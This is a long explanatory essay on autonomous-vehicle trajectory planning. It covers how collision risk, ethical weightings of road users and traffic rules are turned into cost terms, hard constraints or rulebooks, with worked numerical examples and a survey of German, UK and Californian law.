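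The calculation so far covers one moment, but a candidate trajectory lasts several seconds. Multiplying the chances of a miss at successive moments would greatly overstate the collision risk, because it treats the moments as independent, and a pedestrian who is clear of the car now will probably still be clear a tenth of a second later. Ten time steps with a risk of 0.019 each would give 0.17. Geisslinger and colleagues instead take the highest risk at any moment as the risk of the whole trajectory. This avoids counting the same risk repeatedly, but it ignores duration. If the peak risks are equal, a trajectory that stays beside a cyclist for five seconds gets the same risk as one that passes in one second.

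Multiplying one probability by one harm figure also ignores uncertainty in the other vehicle's speed. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) puts the severity inside the integral, so that each possible position, heading and speed contributes its own severity. On the pedestrian curve above, a speed change of 40 km/h gives a harm of 0.27. If the change is equally likely to be 20 or 60 km/h, the average change is still 40 km/h, but the average harm is 0.39. The method also assigns a different severity to each pair of colliding parts, so a car's front hitting another car's side can count for more than hitting the other car's rear.

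### When the prediction is wrong

All these numbers depend on the predicted density. A prediction is well calibrated if events assigned a probability of 2 per cent happen about 2 per cent of the time. Suppose the true standard deviation of the pedestrian's position is 0.9 metres, not the predicted 0.6. The collision probability on the original line is then 0.082, more than four times the planner's figure. On the line half a metre further out it is 0.026, about fifteen times the planner's figure. The relative error is larger for the safer candidate because its risk depends on the thin tail of the distribution. Raising the weight on risk can't correct this, because a weight multiplies the risk of every candidate by the same factor.

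In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) used the same prediction network as Geisslinger and colleagues and found that it often gave overconfident, physically impossible predictions, especially for the first moments. They switched to a simple model with constant speed and turning rate whenever a prediction exceeded an acceleration limit. They also had to set a minimum spread for each density, because their software adds up the density over a grid of points and a very narrow peak can fall between them. The calculated risk is then zero even if the vehicles collide.

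Some tests can't reveal this kind of error. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) train a planner by trial and error with a cost based on the probability-times-harm formula of Geisslinger and colleagues. For pedestrians and cyclists, they use the recorded future movement plus random noise as the prediction, so the planner never meets a pedestrian who does something quite different from what it predicted. To save computation, they calculate a collision probability only if the outlines of the vehicle and the other road user overlap on their average predicted paths. Unless the outlines include a generous margin, the pedestrian in the table would show no overlap and add no risk.

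A density with a single peak also poorly describes someone who might do one of two things, such as a pedestrian at a crossing who may wait or walk. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that she waits, 2.5 metres from the car's centre line with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, and a 10 per cent chance that she walks. If she walks, the car has a 60 per cent chance of hitting her. The total probability of a collision is just over 6 per cent, but a prediction based only on the most likely future, in which she waits, gives about 1 in 65,000. Geisslinger and colleagues use a single normal distribution around the most likely path. The general method in *Collision Probability Estimation* works with densities of any shape, although its fast algorithm is for normal distributions.

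The calculation omits people the sensors have not detected. A child hidden behind the delivery van has no predicted density, so she adds nothing to P_joint. Engineers can place a hypothetical pedestrian at the edge of the hidden area and require the car to be able to stop for her. If that edge is 15 metres ahead, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² can go no faster than about 39 km/h.

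They could instead make the hypothetical pedestrian a soft constraint, but then they have to choose the probability that she is there, which sensors can't measure. If the weight on risk is 1,000 and slowing from 50 to 30 km/h adds 4 to the cost in lost time and comfort, the car slows only when the probability of someone stepping out is above about 1 in 85. This calculation uses the harm figures in the table and assumes that the car would certainly hit anyone who stepped out. The real probability is surely much lower for almost any single parked van, so with these weights the car would pass almost every van at 50 km/h.

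### Whose risk

In the pedestrian example, the car's occupants face almost no danger. With a similarly invented curve for people in vehicles, the pedestrian's risk is more than a hundred times theirs. A cost function that counted only the occupants' injuries would barely penalize failing to slow down or move over.

The choice also arises in ordinary driving. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the example of a car driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving right increases the cyclist's risk, and moving left increases the car's own. Any position in the lane divides the risk between the car and the cyclist, even if the engineers never thought about it. Manufacturers also have a commercial motive to favour their customers. Geisslinger cites research in which people agreed that autonomous vehicles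 should minimise total risk but preferred vehicles that put their own safety first.

The chapter in Austria-Forum's *Autonomes Fahren* that built up the steering cost compares cost minimisation to consequentialism, the ethical view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. It suggests considering the estimated damage to all road users instead of the risk to a single vehicle, and notes that this would require a lot of information about surrounding objects.

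Geisslinger and colleagues report that the German Ethics Commission argued for "balancing risks" in its 2017 code, and that the European Commission's expert group (2020) treats dilemmas, in which someone is bound to be hurt, as a limiting case of risk management. The expert group recommended shared ethical principles for managing risk, but held that no single principle for distributing it is enough. It also asked that pedestrians and cyclists have a similar level of protection to other road users. On this approach, the engineers' main task is to distribute small risks in everyday traffic rather than to choose between victims in rare dilemmas.

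### Five principles in one planner

Geisslinger and colleagues set out to turn those recommendations into a planner. Four of their five principles are terms in the risk cost, which Geisslinger and colleagues write as:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

J_B is the average risk over all road users, and minimising it gives the lowest total risk. J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, so it penalises inequality. J_M takes the greatest harm anyone would suffer in a collision, however unlikely the collision, and raises it to a power γ of at least 1. This term is meant to protect the worst-off person, an idea that Geisslinger and colleagues take from the philosopher John Rawls. J_R gives less weight to people responsible for the danger.

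The fifth principle is a maximum acceptable risk. The planner sorts candidate trajectories into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above the maximum risk, and valid. It then chooses the candidate with the lowest cost from the best level available. Among valid candidates, comfort and progress count as well as risk. If no candidate is valid, only risk counts. In Geisslinger and colleagues' example, overtaking a cyclist would exceed the maximum, so the car stays behind, however much time it loses. The limit is therefore a hard constraint whenever some candidate can meet it. Geisslinger and colleagues do not set a value for the limit. They suggest the safety of human drivers as a first indication, but expect the public to demand considerably more safety than that.

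The terms can conflict. In *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) object, according to the summary in *Considering Perspectives*, that the planner takes some principles out of context and that in certain scenarios they directly oppose each other. A numerical example supports the second objection. Suppose one candidate gives each of two people a risk of 0.004, and another gives them 0.001 and 0.0035. Both people are safer under the second. But with equal weights on J_B and J_E, the sum of these two terms is 0.004 for the first candidate and 0.00475 for the second, so minimising it selects the candidate that is worse for both people.

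Equal weights don't give the terms equal influence either. If γ is near 1, a harm of 0.45 enters J_M at nearly its full value, whereas typical risks are in the thousandths. In the pedestrian example, γ would have to be about 7 to reduce J_M to 0.004. With a small γ, the planner would choose trajectories mainly by the severity of collisions that will almost certainly not happen.

Averaging creates another problem. Geisslinger and colleagues divide the total risk by the number of road users so that the size of the risk term doesn't depend on how many there are, but the comfort and progress terms aren't divided. If one pedestrian faces a risk of 0.0083 and no one else faces any, that risk adds 0.0042 to J_B in a scene with two road users and 0.0004 in a scene with twenty. This term's penalty for not slowing down is therefore a tenth as large in the busier scene, although the pedestrian is in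 the same danger.

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with two others in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some taken from recorded traffic and others designed to be dangerous. The "selfish" planner minimised only the ego vehicle's risk, and the "standard" one did not account for risk. The ethical planner used equal weights and omitted the responsibility term because the simulated road users did not react to the car. Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so they compared the 100 highest values for each group. Both planners that accounted for risk reduced it for everyone. The ego vehicle's risk was similar under the selfish and ethical planners, but the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, was clearly lower under the ethical one. Pedestrians and cyclists still had a higher risk than the ego vehicle, but their risk fell by more than the ego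 vehicle's rose.

This result is weaker than it looks, because the ethical planner was minimising the same risk estimates used to evaluate it. The harm in the simulated accidents is a better check, though it too is calculated with the harm model. By this measure, the ethical and selfish planners caused similar total harm to pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and to the small number of accidents. Both explanations are plausible, but the main claim, that the ethical planner protects vulnerable people better, still rests on the planner's own estimates. When the Technical University of Munich announced the work (TUM, 2023), it had tested the software only in simulation and was planning road tests with a research vehicle.

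### Collective risk

That planner estimates all risks from the ego vehicle's point of view. *Considering Perspectives* argues that this is incomplete because two road users may know very different amounts about each other. For example, a car overtaking through a slower driver's blind spot may have an excellent view of that driver, who does not know it is there.

Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore calculate two risk costs. The egoistic cost uses the ego vehicle's uncertainty about the others, and the altruistic cost uses the ego vehicle's estimate of the others' uncertainty about it. The collective cost is the average of the two. They tested all three costs in 683 scenarios (547 at a T-junction, 71 merges and 65 from recorded highway traffic), with the other drivers' uncertainty at low, moderate and high levels.

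The collective planner increased the ego vehicle's risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent compared with the egoistic planner, and reduced each other road user's by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic planner had the worst total, because it put the ego vehicle at considerable risk for little extra benefit to the others. In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic vehicle turned left ahead of an approaching car, while the collective one waited for it. In a merge, the collective vehicle took a narrow gap when the others could predict its movements well, and dropped back to a larger one when they couldn't.

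Considering others' risk delayed the collective vehicle only slightly. At the T-junction, the egoistic vehicle covered 52.3 metres on average and the collective one between 51.7 and 52.0. In the merges, the collective vehicle went slightly further than the egoistic one at low and moderate uncertainty, but not quite as far at high uncertainty.

However, the percentages are changes in a calculated cost rather than in crashes, and four-fifths of the scenarios come from one type of junction. Tolksdorf and colleagues also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models of what other people expect a car to do are still at an early stage. In real traffic, a surprised driver may brake or swerve, which is a good reason to count surprise as danger. The other vehicles in these simulations never reacted, so surprise had no consequences, and part of the measured benefit is that the ego vehicle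 became easier to predict. Tests with road users who respond are needed to find out whether that prevents injuries.

### Discounting the risk of people who break rules

The responsibility term is the most contentious part of the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues. It is J_R = Σ r_i R_i, where R_i is road user i's risk and r_i is that person's responsibility, between 0 and 1. The term reduces how much the person's risk counts. The planner first computes the area the person could reach without breaking a traffic rule. Under the traffic rules, the person is responsible for a predicted collision if it lies outside that area but is physically possible, and not if it lies inside. Drivers of motor vehicles always carry a small responsibility because their vehicles' mass and speed bring more danger into traffic, and a driver who runs into the car in front is more responsible than the driver of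 that car.

One argument for the term is fairness. If a cyclist riding correctly and a driver who has run a red light are both in danger, and the car can fully protect only one of them, many people would say that the driver who created the danger should bear more of it. The other argument is deterrence. Pedestrians who know that an autonomous car will always stop may walk out in front of it, and Geisslinger and colleagues hope the term would discourage this. They cite the EU expert group's aim of "creating a culture of responsibility".

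The deterrence argument is weak, because it works only if pedestrians know about the discount and believe that the car might not stop. A car that is visibly less careful with jaywalkers would also endanger people who had no choice. A child who chases a ball into the road deserves as much protection as an adult on the pavement. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that the software can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for his life, and they leave open how large the discount should be for each kind of violation.

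Even a moderate discount on a person's risk can change what the car does. For the pedestrian in the table, with a weight of 1,000 on her risk and a cost of 4 for slowing down, staying at 50 km/h costs 8.3 and slowing to 30 km/h costs 6.0, so the car slows. If she is crossing where she shouldn't and the planner halves the weight on her risk, staying at 50 km/h costs 4.2 and slowing costs 5.0, so the car keeps its speed. Her risk is then four times what it would have been on a legal crossing, which is a severe penalty for jaywalking, whatever duty of care drivers legally owe to people who break the rules.

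As printed, the formula can also favor increasing a responsible person's risk, because J_B divides the risks by the number of road users and J_R does not. With five road users and a responsibility of 0.5, that person's risk enters the cost with a factor of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so increasing it lowers the sum of these two terms. This contradicts Geisslinger and colleagues' statement that the planner never tries to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit. They keep r_i below 1 so that nobody's risk drops out entirely, but J_R would also have to be divided by the number of road users to remove the error. The 2,000 scenarios could not have exposed it, because the responsibility term was switched off.

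## Turning traffic law into cost terms

The responsibility term and any cost term for the ego vehicle's own violations both depend on knowing which movements would break a traffic rule. To put a rule into a cost function, engineers turn it into a violation measure, a formula that gives zero for a trajectory that obeys the rule and a larger number the worse the trajectory breaks it. Traffic rules usually state only what drivers must or must not do, so engineers have to decide how to compare the severity of different violations of the same rule.

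### Speed limits

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving company nuTonomy specified its cars' behaviour. It gives three ways to measure a violation of a speed limit. The first is 1 if the car ever exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. The second is the time spent above the limit, and the third multiplies that time by the largest excess. Censi and colleagues find the yes/no measure of little practical use, because a car may have to break a rule for a more important reason and should then break it as little as possible.

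In an invented example, the ego vehicle is behind a van doing 45 km/h on a road with two lanes in each direction and a 50 km/h limit. To overtake, the ego vehicle has to gain 20 metres on the van. One candidate trajectory does this at 55 km/h and the other at 65 km/h.

| Overtaking speed | Yes/no | Seconds above the limit | Seconds × excess in km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 km/h | 1 | 7.2 | 36 |
| 65 km/h | 1 | 3.6 | 54 |

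The yes/no measure ranks the two equally. Time above the limit is lower at 65 km/h, because a faster car finishes overtaking sooner, while the product is lower at 55 km/h. But the product is a weak deterrent here, because it stays below 72, twice its value at 55 km/h, however fast the car overtakes. The time shrinks almost as quickly as the excess grows.

Squaring the excess solves this problem. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (Ye, Lv and colleagues, 2026) does this in one of the six rule costs used to train its planner. That cost averages the squared excess over the trajectory, which makes the cost of overtaking at 65 km/h four and a half times that of overtaking at 55.

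Ye and colleagues penalise only speed above the legal limit. Many planners instead penalise any deviation from a target speed. Werling and colleagues, for example, penalise the squared difference between end speed and desired speed. If the target is the 50 km/h limit, driving at 40 then gets the same penalty as driving at 60, and slowing to 30 beside a row of parked cars gets four times that penalty. A planner does need some term that rewards progress, because otherwise standing still would often have the lowest cost. Ye and colleagues use a separate term for progress, so the weight on obeying the limit doesn't also determine how strongly the planner avoids driving slowly.

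The results show no clear benefit from their speed cost. On the hardest of three test sets in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, the original planner scored 97.4 for speed compliance and the version trained with rule costs scored 98.3. A third version, which had the same extra training without the rule costs, scored 98.4. The rule costs did help with collisions, raising that score from 88.4 without them to 92.1. The speed cost also ignores any moment for which the map data contain no valid limit, so the car could then drive at any speed without increasing the cost.

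### Lane lines and the road edge

Lane-keeping costs often combine a preference for the middle of the lane with the legal duty to stay inside it. Ye and colleagues separate the two. Apart from some smoothing, their cost at one moment is:

C_lane = (max(0, e + W/2 − w_L) / 0.5)² + (max(0, −e + W/2 − w_R) / 0.5)² + 0.05 (e/2)²

Here e is the vehicle's offset to the left of the reference path, W is its width, and w_L and w_R are the distances from the path to the left and right boundaries, all in metres. The first two terms are zero until the vehicle's body crosses a boundary, and the third is a weak pull towards the centre.

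In the delivery-van scene at the start, passing the van within the lane (e = 0.8) has a cost of 0.008, and crossing the centre line (e = 1.5) has a cost of 1.99, about 250 times as much. A pure centring cost of e² would be 0.64 for the first manoeuvre and 2.25 for the second, with no jump at the line. Raising its weight enough to deter crossing would also penalise harmless movement within the lane.

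This formula treats every boundary alike, although traffic law distinguishes between them. A broken line between two lanes in the same direction generally allows a driver to cross when it is safe. A completed lane change should therefore add no cost, and the measure should count only the time the car spends straddling the line. For a solid line, the time and distance beyond it are a reasonable measure. The road edge needs different treatment because there may be a ditch or a pavement full of people beyond it. Emam and Gerdts make staying within the road edge a hard constraint.

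A line's meaning also depends on its direction. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) quotes rule 172 of the UK Highway Code, under which a broken white line across the road at a junction means drivers must give way to traffic on the main road.

### Red lights and stop signs

A car past the stop line at a red light may have entered on green, so the planner needs to know the colour at the moment of crossing to tell whether the car ran the light. Ye and colleagues have no separate cost for red lights. When the light ahead is red, they place the target for the progress term two metres before the stop line. The term penalises only falling short of the target, so the car gains nothing by driving further, but driving through the red light adds no cost either.

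A stop sign requires a longer memory, because a car that has stopped and a car that has not can cross the line at the same speed. Engineers can express such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, use this version of the German stop-line rule:

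G[ (passing the line ∧ stop sign ∧ ¬traffic light) ⇒ O( H₀₋₃ₛ(line ahead ∧ standing still) ) ]

G means "at all times", O means "at some earlier time", and H₀₋₃ₛ means "throughout the preceding three seconds". The symbols ∧, ¬ and ⇒ mean "and", "not" and "implies". Under this rule, a car that passes the line at a stop sign with no relevant traffic light must earlier have stood still behind the line for three seconds. Lin and colleagues set the three-second parameter. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic* gives an informal British version, in which the car must stop until there is a safe gap. A car that waits three seconds and then pulls out in front of a lorry would obey the first rule but break the second.

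### How well a trajectory satisfies a rule

Temporal logic can also give a number, called robustness. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving systems, defines it so that a larger positive number means a trajectory satisfies the rule more strongly, and a more negative one means a worse violation. Software calculates it by replacing "and" and "at all times" with the minimum of the values concerned, "or" and "at some time" with the maximum, and "not" with a change of sign.

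If a car counts as standing still below 0.1 m/s, the robustness of "standing still" is 0.1 minus its speed in m/s. For the stop sign, the software takes the lowest value in each three-second window before the line, then the highest of these minimums. A car whose top speed in its best window is 2 m/s scores −1.9. A car that stops but reaches 0.6 m/s before the three seconds are up scores −0.5, and one that stands for the full three seconds scores +0.1. However, the minimum also includes the distance to the line. A car standing five centimetres short of the line therefore scores +0.05, because the software compares 0.05 metres with 0.1 metres per second and takes the smaller number, although the units differ.

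Lin and colleagues avoid mixing units by measuring the robustness of every condition on a scale from −1 to 1. They simulate possible futures for the car from real traffic data. If a condition such as "line ahead" currently holds, its robustness is the share of sampled future states in which it also holds. If it doesn't, its robustness is minus the share in which it still fails. A trained model estimates these values while the car is driving.

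In one recorded case, a car drove past a stop line without stopping. The software splits the rule into five alternatives, any of which would satisfy it, and their robustness values ranged from −1 to −0.001. Since "or" takes the maximum, the rule scores −0.001, which looks like near-perfect compliance. That score comes from the alternative that the car had already passed the line, which no manoeuvre can change. The software tried that alternative first, rejected it and then tried keeping the car behind the line. It found that the car could start braking as late as 0.6 seconds before the violation, and it corrected the trajectory in 88 milliseconds. The robustness values helped order the search, but the rule's score of −0.001 would have made a poor cost term.

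Using robustness directly as a reward also favors slower driving, even when the car is already within the speed limit. In a 50 km/h zone, a car doing 45 has a robustness of +5 and a car doing 30 has +20. Setting all positive values to zero removes this incentive. But the minimum over a trajectory still reflects only the worst moment, so speeding by 10 km/h for one second scores the same as speeding by 10 km/h for eight.

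### Priority at junctions

Whether the ego vehicle respects another driver's right of way depends partly on what that driver does. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) describes right of way and zipper merging, in which vehicles from two lanes take turns, as difficult to formalise because other drivers' behaviour is uncertain.

Lin and colleagues define the conflict area as the part of a junction where the paths of two vehicles overlap. While in this area, the ego vehicle must not force a vehicle with priority to brake, and it must leave at least one second before that vehicle enters. If the other vehicle goes first, the ego vehicle must wait until at least half a second after it has left. A planned turn that is legal if the other vehicle keeps its speed can become illegal if that vehicle accelerates, so errors in predicting its motion also affect the legal cost.

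Lin and colleagues tested their method on 150 scenarios from recorded German traffic in which a driver had broken one of the rules. It found a compliant trajectory in 98.9 per cent of the stop-line cases but only 75 per cent of the priority cases. A planner that replanned from scratch with mixed-integer optimisation did so in 33.3 per cent of the priority cases. Most of its failures occurred because it simplified the conflict area to a larger polygon, which often left no legal trajectory. When no legal trajectory exists, Lin and colleagues suggest using one that breaks the rules as little as possible, or a fail-safe trajectory.

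### Rules that resist translation

Some rules are deliberately vague, such as the duty to drive at a speed suited to the conditions, which covers fog, ice and a crowd leaving a stadium without listing them. The German motorway rules that Lin and colleagues use make part of this duty precise. They include speed limits for the field of view and for braking, in addition to the posted limit and the limit for the type of vehicle.

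Such limits depend on assumptions about the road. In the example of the child hidden behind the van, a car that can see 40 metres ahead can drive at up to 69 km/h and still stop in time. If the road is slippery and the car can brake only half as hard, the maximum falls to 51 km/h. The planner therefore needs an estimate of grip before it can calculate the legal speed. The formula also doesn't account for the crowd leaving the stadium.

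*An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) argues that direct translation hides assumptions like these inside formulas. At a pedestrian crossing, for example, the car should stop for someone on the crossing, but engineers also have to decide what it should do if the pedestrian crosses a few metres to one side. An adult might wait for the car, whereas a child might think she has right of way there too. Salem and colleagues propose recording each assumption and its legal source in a form that software can check for consistency. They are promoting their own method, but their criticism applies to the stop-line rule, where the three seconds are an engineering choice that looks like a legal requirement.

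Exceptions to traffic rules make the formulas longer. The safe-distance rule used by Lin and colleagues suspends the duty to keep a safe distance for three seconds after another car cuts in, since the ego vehicle didn't create the short gap. Another exception applies when an officer waves traffic through a red light, but the planner can apply it only if the perception software recognises the gesture. If the planner takes its speed limits from a map, the map may not include temporary signs, such as a 30 km/h limit at roadworks. In the United States, drivers may also have to stop for a stopped school bus, and no map marks the place in advance.

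Local driving customs are even harder to turn into cost terms. Censi and colleagues mention the "Massachusetts left", in which a driver turns left just as the light goes green, before oncoming traffic starts moving. They suggest learning some parameters, such as the clearance to an obstacle, from local driving data, while keeping the safety rules at a higher priority. This is sensible for clearance, but a planner that learned when to turn left from Boston drivers would learn to turn when oncoming traffic has the right of way.

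Writing all these rules by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to use language models. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that such models often retrieve irrelevant provisions or miss applicable ones unless they reason from a structured description of the traffic scene. In tests on Chinese law and 5,897 scenarios, its method, which uses such a description, improved accuracy by 36.9 per cent for mandatory requirements and 38.2 per cent for prohibitions. These figures don't show how many requirements were still wrong. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) finds that language models often produce incomplete logic unless someone first simplifies or restructures the text. For now, a lawyer or engineer would have to check each formula before it was used in a car.

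### What the law requires of automated vehicles

German law comes closest to making every traffic rule a hard constraint. Section 1e(2) of the Road Traffic Act, as summarised by the Library of Congress (2021), requires an autonomous vehicle to be able to comply with traffic regulations independently. If it could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself into a minimal-risk state, which generally means stopping in the safest place it can reach. The vehicle can then propose manoeuvres to a human technical supervisor, who decides whether to approve one. The implementing ordinance, which Verkehrslexikon (2022) reproduces with an amendment of 12 May 2026, still refers to sections 1d to 1h of the Act, so the framework remains in place, although the wording of section 1e may have changed.

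When a vehicle stops in a minimal-risk state, the operator has a legal duty to remove it from the road without delay. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the German industry association Bitkom argues for a more practical reading of that duty, in line with the rules for ordinary vehicles.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is more lenient, counting a vehicle as travelling legally if the risk that it commits a traffic infraction is acceptably low. The Act also requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government published a draft on 17 June 2026 in a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), but the principles were still unfinished that autumn. The law firm CMS, in *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, counts ten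 draft principles and gives 9 September as the consultation's closing date. Obeying traffic rules is one of five themes, which also include hazard anticipation and adaptability to road conditions. The British Insurance Brokers' Association, BIBA (2026), expects the final version to go before Parliament in 2027, and Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary papers, gives late 2027 as the date for the full framework.

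Under California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024 and effective July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The notice goes to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which controls the company's permit, but it is not an ordinary traffic ticket. It records that a violation happened. To find out why, the manufacturer would have to check which cost term in its planner outweighed the rule.

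### Whether a car may break a rule for a good reason

Suppose the limit on a motorway is 100 km/h and most drivers are doing 115. The argument for letting an automated car match them is that a slower car makes others brake and change lanes, which creates risk. Careful human drivers often keep up with traffic for this reason. But at 115 km/h the car's braking distance is 32 per cent longer than at 100, and any harm proportional to the energy of a crash is 32 per cent greater. A large fleet that matched the traffic would also help to keep everyone's speed above the limit. If the planner estimates that driving at 100 is dangerous, it can choose the slow lane and leave a larger gap.

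Routine speeding has little legal support either. In Germany, the car can almost always continue at the legal speed, so it rarely has to choose between a violation and a stop. The British test allows a low risk of infractions, but a planner designed to exceed the limit whenever other drivers do would commit them regularly.

The case for crossing a solid line is stronger, because a car behind a broken-down lorry may have no legal way forward, and waiting would block everyone behind it, including ambulances. In an illustrative set of priorities, Censi and colleagues rank being blocked by an obstacle as worse than leaving the lane, so their car would go round the lorry. If the lane boundary is a solid line and no exception applies, German law requires the car to stop and leave the decision to the technical supervisor. Censi and colleagues also let a car cross a double solid line to avoid a collision,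 which is easier to defend than crossing to save time.

Road authorities often paint solid lines to prohibit crossing where drivers can't see far enough to overtake. A soft constraint with one fixed weight applies the same penalty for crossing regardless of visibility. If the delay term keeps growing while the car waits behind a van, it will eventually outweigh that penalty on a blind bend as well as on a straight.

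Some traffic laws include their own exceptions. Rule 129 of the UK Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if this is necessary and the road is clear. Crossing isn't a violation then, so its cost should be zero. Engineers can write the exception as a condition instead of relying on the weights. A car that needs 30 metres of the oncoming lane and drives at 20 km/h will be there for 5.4 seconds. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 75 metres in that time, so the exception should apply only if the first car's sensors detect at least 105 metres of empty road, plus a margin for drivers who exceed the limit.

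## Keeping safety from being traded away: weights, priorities and hard limits

A condition for crossing a solid line covers only one rule in one situation. Elsewhere the planner still relies on the weighted sum, where a large enough reduction in one term can offset any finite increase in another. With the original weights in the double-parked van example, a collision probability of 0.01 adds 10 to the sum, as much as losing 50 metres of progress. A certain collision adds 1,000, as much as losing five kilometres.

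A plan that lasts a few seconds can't lose five kilometres, so the short horizon normally limits such trades. But the limit disappears if engineers add a term that grows while the car waits behind the van. Suppose oncoming traffic prevents the car from crossing the line, and the term adds 0.05 to the cost of waiting for each second the car has stood there. At first, squeezing past costs 14.9 more than waiting. After just under five minutes, it costs less, and the car drives into the gap with a one-in-fifty chance of a collision, although the gap is no wider than before.

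Whether this is a fault depends on what the weights mean. The chapter in Austria-Forum's *Autonomes Fahren* distinguishes weights that reflect actual costs from weights that serve as tuning knobs. If the weight of 1,000 reflected a considered judgment of how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a crash, some trade between the two would be right, since nobody drives slowly enough to bring the risk to zero. Weights that engineers adjust until the car drives well don't reflect such a judgment, so engineers have looked for ways to stop the other terms from outweighing safety.

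### Very large weights

The simplest way to keep safety from being traded away is to weight it so heavily that no other term in the cost function can normally match it. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) sorts nine families of driving rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. Most of the researchers work for Torc, but they state that their planner does not represent any production system.

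The planner is a numerical optimiser. For each tier and each time step it has a slack variable s, which measures how far the trajectory breaks the worst-broken rule in that tier. It adds this to the cost:

J_slack = Σ_j ρ_j Σ_k s_jk²

Here j is the tier, k is the time step, and the weights ρ run from 100 million for safety down to 1 for efficiency.

Because the slack is squared, even a weight of 10⁸ barely penalises very small safety violations. A violation of 0.0001 adds 10⁸ × 0.0001² = 1 to the cost function, the same as an efficiency violation of 1. If the penalty were proportional to the violation itself, then above a certain weight the optimiser would satisfy the safety rules exactly whenever it could. Hajieghrary and colleagues chose squares because their solver handles them much more reliably.

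Sharing one slack variable across a tier also makes some violations free. If a trajectory already breaks the road-edge rule by 0.5, it can break the collision rule by up to 0.5 at the same moment without adding anything to the cost. (The first figure is in metres and the second in square metres, a mismatch that Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge.)

Weights this far apart can also slow the solver down. They make the problem badly conditioned, so a tiny change in one direction alters the cost enormously while a large change in another hardly affects it. The planner has to replan every 100 milliseconds. Half of its solutions took 28 milliseconds or less, but the slowest took 5.74 seconds, and the slow ones came mainly from the hard scenes with the worst conditioning. With computing time limited to 90 milliseconds, the slowest took 104 milliseconds, but 11.9 per cent of the searches reached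 the limit and returned the best trajectory they had found by then.

Hajieghrary and colleagues tested the planner in 150 simulated scenarios from Waymo's public driving data. Its average compliance with sixteen safety and traffic rules was within 0.04 percentage points of a replay of the human driver. It did worse than the replay on some rules, including by 2.9 points on avoiding surfaces that a car can't drive on and by 2.3 on the speed limit. The planner relaxed its collision term in 2.5 per cent of time steps, more often than its speed-limit term (1.6 per cent), which is one tier lower. Relaxing the collision term means coming closer than a set distance, which need not end in contact, and in some scenes no trajectory may have kept that distance. Still, Hajieghrary and colleagues claim only that the weights bias the planner towards the right priorities.

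Weights can guarantee an order if each rule contributes only a yes or a no. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, number N rules from the most important to the least and calculate a reward, where higher is better:

R = Σ_i a^(N−i+1) · [1 if rule i holds, otherwise 0] + average robustness

The number a is slightly above 2, so each rule has a larger weight than all the rules below it combined. With three rules and a = 2.01, the weights are 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01. A trajectory that satisfies only the first rule scores 8.12, and one that satisfies only the other two scores 6.05. The gap is 2.07, and differences in average robustness can close at most 2.01 of it, so the first trajectory always ranks higher.

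The planner gets this guarantee by ignoring how severe a collision is. If every candidate collides, the reward next depends on whether the car crosses a solid line, so a hard impact inside the lane outranks a gentle one outside it. The reward also has many local maxima, so to avoid getting stuck in a poor one, the planner first picks the best of 7,776 coarse trajectories. It then refines that trajectory using a smooth version of the formula, which no longer separates the ranks exactly.

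In simulation, this planner behaved sensibly with the same settings in every scene. The car stopped behind a stationary vehicle if it was going slowly enough, and otherwise swerved into a gap in the next lane, or onto the shoulder if there was no gap. It passed a double-parked vehicle without leaving its lane. Planning took at most 0.14 seconds per cycle. But Veer and colleagues report only six scenes and gave the planner the other vehicles' future movements, so the test shows that the priorities work when the predictions are right.

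### Rulebooks

Censi and colleagues replace the weights with an explicit order. Their rulebook is a finite set of rules with a priority relation between them. Each rule has a measure of how badly a trajectory violates it. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, the other violates some higher-priority rule more.

The priority relation can be partial. One rule may rank above another, two rules may have the same rank, or engineers may leave two rules unranked relative to each other. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives collision avoidance and correct indicator use as an example of a pair with a clear ranking, and the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of a pair without one.

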